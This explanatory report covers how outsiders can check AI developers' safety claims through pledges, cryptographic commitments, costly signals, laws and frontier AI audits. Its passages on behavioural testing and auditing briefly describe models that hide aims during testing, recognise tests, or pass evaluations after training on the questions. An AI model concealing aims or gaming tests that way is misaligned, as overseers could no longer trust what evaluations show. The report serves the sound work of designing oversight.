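# How outsiders can check an AI developer's stated intentions when the public suspects bad faith

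## What can and cannot be checked about an intention

AI developers, the companies that train and offer advanced AI models, publicly state their intentions, including the behavior they train a model to have, the uses they forbid, and the conditions under which they would hold back a more powerful model. Most of the facts that would confirm or refute these statements are held inside the company, and many people do not believe the statements. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the headquarters of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, when it began trading on the stock market in November 2026. A coalition had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Outsiders can test what a developer says through pledges with penalties, audits, tests of the model itself, cryptographic and hardware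 proofs, and protected disclosure by employees.

The field goes back to a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019 and the report that came out of it, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). In it, Brundage and colleagues observed that companies were publishing ethics principles while outsiders had no good way to compare those principles with the companies' conduct. They proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. OpenAI's summary lists the ten mechanisms the report recommends. Four concern institutions (outside audits, red-teaming exercises in which testers attack a system, bounties for finding flaws, and shared incident reports), three concern software, and three concern hardware and access to computing power. The report acknowledges that narrow claims are easier to verify than the general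 ones people care about, that a checkable claim may go unchecked, and that those who catch a false one may lack the power to do anything about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading companies, still cites the 2020 report.

### How a developer makes and serves a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one text into another. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The next stage is post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as refinement for specific tasks. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, or has people and other models score its answers,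 and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A goal such as honesty enters largely at this stage, through the examples and the scoring rules.

Training an AI model produces a file. The developer loads this file onto chips in a data center, runs users' questions through it and sends back the answers. The developer usually adds its own instructions to each question and also runs classifiers, programs that detect and block forbidden requests. Users see only text, and cannot tell from a reply which file produced it or whether the developer replaced that file the night before.

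A developer can commit to the exact contents of a file without showing it to anyone. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string. Changing a single weight gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that matches or to reconstruct the file from the string. Publishing the string is called a cryptographic commitment. If a developer publishes the string for its weights in March, an auditor who receives a file in June can recompute the string and check whether it is the March file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secured hardware that would compute such strings at training, evaluation and deployment, so that a developer could not submit one model for testing and sell another.

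The string establishes sameness and nothing more. A deceitful model has as good a fingerprint as an honest one.

### From intentions to acts

Nobody outside a company can observe its intentions. Intentions are states of mind, they may differ among people in the same company, and they concern situations that may not have come up yet. Suppose two developers have behaved identically so far, but one intends to keep its promise and the other intends to drop it once keeping it becomes expensive. Outsiders cannot tell which is which by inspecting their conduct up to that point.

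An outsider can break a stated intention into claims about acts and facts, and look for evidence against each. Brundage and colleagues borrow a method for this, called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, from nuclear, aviation and defense engineering. The engineer breaks a broad claim into subclaims, attaches evidence to each, and writes out the argument that connects them, recording any unsupported claim as an assumption. For a stated intention, the assumptions deserve the most attention because a doubter must still take them on trust.

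Whether outsiders can check a stated intention depends a lot on its wording. One sample claim in the 2020 report is "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", which an auditor with the protocols and the access records could refute. Another is a promise to act in line with society's interests, which hardly any record could refute. The report adds that developers' claims are often too vague to assess using the limited information developers publish.

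The statement "we train the model to be honest" combines what the developer aims at with what the training achieves, and a sincere developer can fail at the second. Some claims about the aim can be checked, such as that the instructions to graders reward honest answers, that no training data teaches the model to mislead users in the company's favor, and that these records are complete. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a plan for this kind of check. In version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, the company undertakes to keep central logs of all critical development work and to have AI search them for, among other things, training processes or data "out of line with the public Constitution", the document that sets out how Claude should behave. This is much closer to evidence than a statement of values, but Anthropic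 both keeps the logs and searches them, so an outsider still has to assume that nothing is missing.

Checking the result of the training is hard for a different reason. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model which hides an aim during testing can leave the same behavioral record as a model that never had the aim. They consider behavioral tests sufficient to show that a capability is present or to put bounds on bias, but insufficient to show that deception or a hidden objective is absent. An honest score on a thousand questions is therefore good evidence of how a model handles those questions and others like them, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves outside testing if it can recognize a test.

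**"We do not allow use X"** can mean that the terms of service forbid X, that software blocks it, or that staff close the accounts of people who try it. A reader can quickly check the terms, and anyone with an account can send test requests and count the refusals. One success refutes a claim that X is impossible, but no number of refusals proves it. Exceptions are harder to find. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes classifiers against chemical and biological weapons work, and access controls that exempt trusted users from those classifiers. Such exemptions may be sensible, for instance for vaccine researchers, but the public can't learn about them by testing the ordinary product. Checking a claim about exempt customers requires a list of exemptions that someone other than the developer has examined.

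The statement **"we will slow down if Y"** has a trigger, a judge who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and an act. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In version 3.0, it promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay would last only until Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead. It also promises to delay if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case it would delay until it matched them. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell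 whether these scenarios apply and will have to use its judgment. An outsider with access to the data centers might be able to establish whether training stopped, but whether it should have stopped depends on what Anthropic believed about its rivals' unreleased work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Amodei, 2026). This promise depends on a change in belief rather than an external event, so as long as the belief does not change, no evidence about the company's actions could show that the promise had been broken.

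In the same essay, Amodei writes that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A start date is a checkable fact, but a checker would first have to establish which act the company delayed, because press accounts disagreed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a public release, although in the lines he quotes, holding back releases is a separate measure that lasts until the company has improved its misuse classifiers.

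Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether anyone could know that the motive for the delay was not "safety-washing". Archimedes suggested that Anthropic had perhaps just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Chip records could show that no large pretraining run took place in December, but not that one would otherwise have taken place, because only the company had the schedule. If Anthropic had published a cryptographic commitment to its training plan in October, it could have proved later that the plan existed, though a deceptive developer could commit to a sham plan too. The delay also did not visibly hurt the company's investors. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which makes it easier to imagine an insincere developer doing the same.

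Some goals are easier to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the vague aim of "world-class" internal red-teaming, but the goal beneath it was specific. By January 1, 2027, an internal method for breaking through its chemical and biological safeguards should match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on October 6, 2026. The company made the comparison itself, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates self-reported evaluations as giving very little confidence on their own, but outsiders now know which comparison to repeat.

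### Lying, selecting, rewording and changing one's mind

People who accuse a developer of bad faith may mean quite different things, and checking the developer's actions catches some kinds of bad faith far better than others.

A developer **lies** when it states something it knows to be untrue. If the lie is about a fact, such as which model it serves or how many chips it ran, a checker with the right records can catch it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes a false declaration from an honest declaration of something the rules forbid. Catching the first requires evidence that does not come from the declarer, while catching the second only requires comparing the declaration with the rules. A lie about an intention is harder to catch. A developer that promises a pause it never means to make has not yet broken its promise, so unless someone finds an internal message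 that reveals the lie, there is no evidence until the conditions for the pause are met and the developer does not pause.

A check that covers only what the developer chose to state cannot detect selective reporting. If a company runs five evaluations and publishes only the best result, that result is still true. To catch the omission, the checker has to pick the questions, or the developer has to claim completeness ("these are all the evaluations we ran"), which an unlisted evaluation would refute. Claims of completeness are probably the most useful claims a doubter could ask for and the ones developers offer least often.

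**Rewording** is the easiest to detect, because anyone who kept the old text can compare it with the new. Anthropic lists the versions of its policy with redlines, copies that mark each change, including versions 3.1 to 3.4 between April and July 2026. For version 3.0, a complete rewrite, it listed no redline and explained the changes in a separate post. The changelog also records smaller edits. On May 14, 2025, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models. The old text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats the standard had to withstand. The new text excluded sophisticated insiders in general, and all insiders compromised by states. Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, according to its post on version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Its stated reason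 was that the dangers in question did not warrant protection against those groups. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot confirm a company's reason for a change by comparing texts, only what changed and when.

A **sincere change of mind** is not bad faith, but it leaves much the same evidence as a plan to drop the commitment from the start. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped this requirement. Anthropic gave three reasons: tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements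 alone. It replaced many firm promises with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, and argued that defining the higher safeguards so loosely that compliance became easy would have betrayed the policy's spirit. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relays a blunter account from an executive, who saw no sense in unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead." According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything.

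Anthropic's known actions fit both a sincere intention to pause and no intention to pause at all. Anthropic stresses that it changed its promise openly and before reaching the higher levels. But a developer that had never meant to pause would also want to rewrite the promise before it came due, so the timing does little to settle the question. Dated internal records might help, for example if they showed staff struggling with the ambiguous tests well before the pause became inconvenient. Even these would show only what people wrote at the time, and a determined skeptic could doubt that too.

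### How much a favorable finding should move a doubter

Suppose a checker examines a developer and reports that all is well. Probability theory has a rule for how far this should shift a listener's belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a listener gives, before the finding, that the developer is acting in good faith. The posterior odds are the odds the listener gives after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the developer is acting in good faith, divided by its probability if the developer is not. The figures below are invented for illustration.

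Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is acting in good faith, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). If an honest auditor passes 95% of sincere developers and 10% of insincere ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. Multiplying the listener's odds by this ratio raises them to about 2.4, which is about a 70% chance of good faith.

That calculation takes the auditor's honesty for granted, which is exactly what a suspicious public won't do. So let c be the chance, in the listener's estimation, that the checker is captured: through money, friendship or dependence it no longer reports unwelcome findings, and it passes every developer it examines. The ratio for a pass becomes

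(c + (1 − c) × 0.95) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.10)

A regulator who knows the auditors and has read their files might put c at 2%, while a skeptic who has seen only the press release might put it at 50%.

| Chance of capture (c) | Sincere developer passes | Insincere developer passes | Ratio for a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after an unfavorable finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 70% | 1.4% |
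| 2% (regulator) | 95.1% | 11.8% | 8.1 | 67% | 1.4% |
| 50% (skeptic) | 97.5% | 55% | 1.8 | 31% | 1.4% |

The regulator and the skeptic both started out thinking there was a 20% chance that the developer was sincere, and both heard the same news. One now thinks the developer is probably sincere and the other still thinks it probably isn't, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

Better auditing does little for the skeptic, who sees a 50% chance that the auditor is captured. Even if an honest auditor would pass every sincere developer and no insincere one, a pass is only 1/c times as likely for a sincere developer as for an insincere one, where c is the chance of capture. No audit can exceed that ratio. The skeptic's limit is 2, so perfecting the audit raises belief from 31% to 33%. The regulator's limit is 50, and a perfect audit raises belief to 93%. Halving the skeptic's suspicion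 of capture to 25%, without improving the audit, raises belief to about 43%. More auditors also help if their capture and their errors are independent. After passes from four separate auditors, each with a 50% chance of capture, the skeptic's belief reaches about 71%. If a single paymaster could have captured all four at once, the limit is still 2.

The model also assumes that insincerity leaves traces an honest auditor can find. A developer that plans to abandon a promise next year but hasn't yet acted on that plan would pass an audit about as often as a sincere developer, so the ratio would be close to 1 even if c were zero.

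In this model, a captured checker never issues an unfavorable finding, so a listener who sees one knows that the checker was honest. An honest checker fails 90% of insincere developers and 5% of sincere ones, so an unfavorable finding is 18 times as likely if the developer is insincere. The probability that the checker is honest, (1 − c), multiplies both figures and cancels, so the regulator and the skeptic both end up with a 1.4% probability that the developer is sincere.

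That symmetry between the two listeners depends on capture being equally likely for sincere and insincere developers. If only insincere developers capture their checkers, and do so half the time, an unfavorable finding has a ratio of 9 instead of 18, which is still far stronger evidence than the skeptic can get from a pass. A developer's admirers can make the reverse argument, that the checker may be hostile and would then fail any developer. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of this should give an unfavorable finding a ratio of only about 1.8.

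## Public pledges and the cost of breaking them

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that do not bind the sender, and that no outsider, such as a court, can check. Cheap talk can still inform when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when two drivers meet on a narrow road and neither gains by lying about which side they will take. But a developer gains customers, recruits and lighter regulation from a reputation for caution whether or not it is cautious. Sincere and insincere developers will therefore both say that they would stop if the danger grew too great, so the statement gives outsiders almost no evidence of which kind of developer made it (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

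A costly signal is a statement or act that the sender pays for, now or later. It distinguishes sincere developers from insincere ones only if the sincere find the price worth paying and the insincere do not. If B is what a developer gains by being believed, and C is what the signal costs it, the condition is

C for a sincere developer < B < C for an insincere developer

A high price alone doesn't show that a developer is sincere. A $10 million gift to a safety charity costs sincere and insincere developers the same amount, so if being believed is worth more than that to all of them, they will all give.

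### Paying in advance and paying on breach

The standard account of what it costs to break a public pledge comes from the study of war. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) asked how state leaders convince other governments that their threats are sincere. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive beforehand, such as mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands by making the threat so publicly that their own citizens will punish them for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon left open why the same logic fails to prevent bluffing in some real cases.

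Both methods also work for a developer, under different conditions. Suppose a six-month delay costs any developer $300 million in sales, and being believed is worth $100 million (all figures here are invented). A developer that values the safety work done in those months at $250 million bears a net cost of $50 million, less than being believed is worth, so it delays, while a developer that places no value on safety bears the full $300 million and does not delay.

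With tied hands, the expected cost is the penalty P, multiplied by the chance q that the developer breaks its pledge and the chance d that somebody establishes the breach. Putting this into the condition above gives

B / (d × q of the insincere) < P < B / (d × q of the sincere)

Suppose the benefit of making the pledge, B, is $100 million, a breach has a 50% chance of being detected, and the chance of a breach is 80% for an insincere developer and 5% for a sincere one. The penalty then has to be between $250 million and $4 billion for the pledge to distinguish the two. If the penalty is smaller, the insincere developer makes the pledge too. If it is larger, neither does, because even a sincere developer may be unable to keep its word. When the penalty exceeds anything a developer could gain by a breach, an insincere company that has made the pledge will keep it, so the public gets the promised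 conduct but learns nothing about motives.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noticed that Fearon's two signals differ in when the sender takes a loss and in whether that loss depends on keeping the promise, so two other combinations are possible. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied all four types of signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | CSET's examples for AI |
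|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | In advance | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | None | Sustained verification, accounting for chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | In advance | The sender recovers some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models |
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | Public promises to test models |

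Quek also tested how ordinary people respond. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about an imaginary country that threatened war over territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. At a cost of 2, only reducible costs made the threat more credible than one with no cost. For the other three mechanisms, a cost of 2 made no difference, but a cost of 10 made the threat clearly more credible. An online sample judging an imaginary dispute is very different from the public judging an AI company, but if the same pattern holds, pledges that are only mildly inconvenient will persuade hardly anyone.

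### What developers have put at stake

A published safety framework constrains a developer because breaking it would damage the developer's reputation. The damage depends on outsiders noticing a breach and agreeing that it is one, so exceptions in the text reduce it. Anthropic's old policy had such an exception in a footnote. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to any case where a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

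Karnofsky (2026), who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy, points out in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that readers easily got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post, recalled Anthropic employees saying in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit promise and that outsiders should hold the company to it. If that recollection is right, Anthropic gained the trust people give to a firm promise, even though the policy's wording meant it would face a smaller penalty for changing course.

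Company charters have a similar weakness. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it, but OpenAI decides which projects qualify. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue them for failing to do so. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy also requires consultation with a trust that elects some of the directors, followed by board approval, before the policy can be changed, which slows a retreat from the policy but doesn't penalize it.

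Forgone revenue is harder to fake than a stated intention. *The Deferral Trap* (2026) recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and offered the model only to selected partners. Outsiders cannot easily estimate how much revenue Anthropic gave up, because the partners had access and, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a safeguarded successor went on general release in June. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit that grades AI companies twice a year.

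Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence. The company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Such refusals then put more government business at risk. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a national security directive of June 5 that ordered agencies to drop any AI supplier that restricts official use of its products. A developer that did not care about its limits would have had little reason to give up that business, though it might have hoped to recover some of the loss through goodwill.

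Accepting losses to keep a limit does not show that the limit works. The Future of Life Institute reports that when journalists pressed Anthropic's chief executive about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

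### The record since 2023

News reports in July 2026, such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), drew on the same index. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, under 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades. Of the five companies that had published a safety framework, four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though Anthropic still came first overall, with a C+.

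Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The institute says it could not verify what companies told it. Neither problem much weakens the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. The overall grades deserve more caution. Mistral, which received an F, replied that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights and leave safety controls to the customer. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to lower safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous system without them, provided that OpenAI first confirms that the risk has changed, announces the adjustment, and keeps its protections above the rival's.

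Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three disputes over specific releases and draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

- xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a public honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.
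- In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity, which critics took to require safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
- Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. That same month, an updated reasoning mode scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that the mode ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed it was safe to launch.

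Nobody in these disputes contested the scores. The companies contested whether their pledges applied, and no outside body had the authority to decide.

OpenAI made its best-known pledge in July 2023, when it promised to give a new team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years, to study how to control AI smarter than people. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune*, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, reported that it had never received anything close to 20%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and would do it, but he did not address the 20% figure. The pledge was hard to check even though it specified a number, because OpenAI had not published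 the total from which to calculate the 20%, outsiders had no usage records, and the four years do not end until July 2027.

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary text covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord's legal status fairly accurately. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence,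 and that officials were considering giving the accord legal force. For now, signing does little to distinguish one company from another, since Anthropic and xAI both signed even though the Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic its highest grade and xAI an F two months earlier.

The statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" appeared on November 18, 2026. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized it, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cite the pause pledge that the company dropped in February. Anthropic had already argued in its new policy that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. In Fearon's terms, the statement is an audience cost of dropping the pledge. How much it hurts Anthropic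 depends on whether customers, recruits and investors act on it.

### How law puts a price on a statement

State consumer-protection laws forbid deceptive claims about products, and attorneys general can often sue over such claims without proving intent to deceive. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June. As Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Whoever wins, such a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents showing what it knew when it made a claim. The attorneys general will see those documents first, and the public may see only what comes out in court.

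Securities law comes closer to testing a state of mind. A company that offers shares to the public files a registration statement, and investors can sue over a materially untrue statement in it without proving intent. Under the US Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision (2015), a company can be liable for a stated opinion if it did not hold that opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would need. In its amended filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and that it based this on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed. Putting that expectation in the filing gave investors a way to challenge it in court. However, only investors who lose money have this remedy, and a false reassurance that keeps the share price up causes them no loss until someone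 exposes it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, so a developer that breaks its own published rules also breaks the law. If developers materially change the framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek it.

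New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Regulators will learn more from these laws than the public will. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and plans to publish only anonymized summaries.

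### Whether liability teaches companies to promise less

If breaking a promise is expensive, a company's lawyers will advise it to promise little. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its voluntary scaling policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to keep the scaling policy focused on its most central measures. Failing to follow the scaling policy does not breach SB 53, though a lie in it about managing catastrophic risk would still be illegal. Vagueness also protects companies in court. In a 2017 case against Hewlett-Packard, a federal appeals court held that investors could not sue over a code of ethics, because such a code is "inherently aspirational".

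The fine can hardly explain this caution. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at the time at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. Lawsuits, disclosure of internal documents and an official finding of dishonesty probably worry a company more.

Fewer promises may also mean that the penalty is working. If breaking a promise carries no penalty, every developer makes one and outsiders learn nothing from it. A large penalty deters developers that never meant to keep their promises. The objection is stronger where it deters sincere developers too, which happens when keeping a promise depends on things they do not control. Suppose the sincere developer in the earlier example has a 50% chance of having to break its pledge, because the pledge depends on rivals' conduct or on ambiguous tests. The highest penalty it would accept then falls from $4 billion to $400 million, while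 the lowest that deters the insincere developer stays at $250 million. A promise to publish a report every six months does not have this problem, since a company can nearly always keep it.

A penalty can also distort the judgment that triggers it. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could mean a ruinous slowdown. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky on the resulting "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Anthropic could have kept its pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause while arguing that the added risk was small, or dropped it openly and published more about its risks. GovAI's researchers prefer the last option, partly because of the pressure on such judgments, but worry that other companies will drop their pledges without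 the added openness.

A legal minimum would limit how far companies could retreat from their pledges. SB 53 lists the topics that a framework must address but leaves the substance to the developer. Gallagher wants an independent body to write the standards, as one does for financial accounts, but cites the policy analyst Dean Ball's opposing view that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to set fixed rules. Until there is a legal minimum, Gallagher argues, an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with its compliance framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass.

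## What an outside audit examines and how much deception it can rule out

If auditors hold a developer only to its own framework, the developer benefits from writing one that promises little. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, therefore has auditors both verify the company's claims and judge its systems and practices against laws, industry standards and best practice. Any customer can test a product, but an auditor also sees information that the company keeps from the public.

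### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with a contract that names the claims, the scope and each side's duties. Before testing, the auditor writes down the questions, the measurements and the results that would count as a failure. This practice, which scientists call pre-registration, keeps either side from later dismissing an unwelcome result as irrelevant. The auditor chooses the methods and may widen the scope if something unexpected turns up.

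A badly chosen scope can make an accurate finding misleading. Developers run many models, including internal research versions, previews for partners and versions adapted to a single customer. An auditor may correctly find that the public product is well controlled but miss a riskier model running elsewhere in the company, an error that *Frontier AI Auditing* calls portfolio blindness. The audited model may also behave differently once someone loosens a filter or connects it to a new tool. Good security around the public service is little evidence that the servers storing the weights are secure, and a thief could run stolen weights without any of the product's safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its chips and how it makes decisions.

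The contract also settles what the company will open. Different kinds of access bear on different stated intentions.

| What the company opens | What the auditor can look at | Stated intentions it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Model internals | Weights, the numbers a model computes while it answers, versions without safeguards | Training goals: whether the model has abilities or aims that its answers do not show |
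| Training processes | Training data, scoring rules, logs, earlier versions of the model | Training goals: whether the company trained for what it said it would |
| Product settings | Added instructions, filters, rules that send different users to different models | Deployment limits, including exemptions for particular customers |
| Allocation of computing power | Which chips ran which jobs, and for how long | Promises to delay or pause training, and claims to have declared every model |
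| Governance records | Release checklists, board minutes, approval emails, decision logs | Conditions for pausing: who judged whether they were met, and on what evidence |
| Staff interviews | Accounts from engineers, managers and directors | All of these: whether daily practice follows the written policy |

Governance records and interviews come closest to showing what a developer intends. Minutes of a meeting at which executives planned to drop a pledge they were about to announce would be direct evidence of bad faith. Finding no such minutes is only weak evidence of good faith, because people who plan to deceive rarely write the plan down.

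Auditors distinguish several levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send questions and read answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before answering. White-box access covers the weights and everything the model computes. Apollo Research (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have white-box access because some models can distinguish tests from real use. Auditors may also need versions of the model without safeguards, since they can't measure how well a model could carry out dangerous requests if it refuses them all.

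Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or model weights. To reduce that risk, they can have auditors work on the premises or on monitored devices, and split the most sensitive material among several people. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy tools, has also tested software with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's test questions, though only on small models that were not in commercial use. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* says the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company could hide problems by refusing access.

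During the tests, the auditor reruns some of the company's own evaluations, attacks the safeguards and compares what staff say with the records. The auditor should also confirm that the model being tested is the one in use. The company must not train on the auditor's questions, because a model trained on them will pass without having the quality being tested. To catch this, an auditor can plant distinctive items among the questions and check later whether a new model has learned them.

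The auditor then writes a report covering the audit's scope, the degree of confidence, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and any access the company refused to give. The company may correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor records the company's objections. Boards and some regulators see the full report, while the public usually gets a summary.

An audit conclusion can go out of date within days. The report should name the model version, safeguard settings and means of user access it depends on, and the auditor should downgrade the conclusion when any of these changes materially. A yearly or half-yearly review may be enough for governance, but a new training run or release needs its own review. Only automated monitoring can keep up with changes to a live product. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to void a finding, and a company with a favorable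 finding has a reason to call every change minor.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor still takes on trust. The cost figures below are loose estimates, and the last column gives the outlook as of January 2026.

| Level | Access | What the auditor still assumes | Time and cost | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
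| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | That the company's statements are largely true | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
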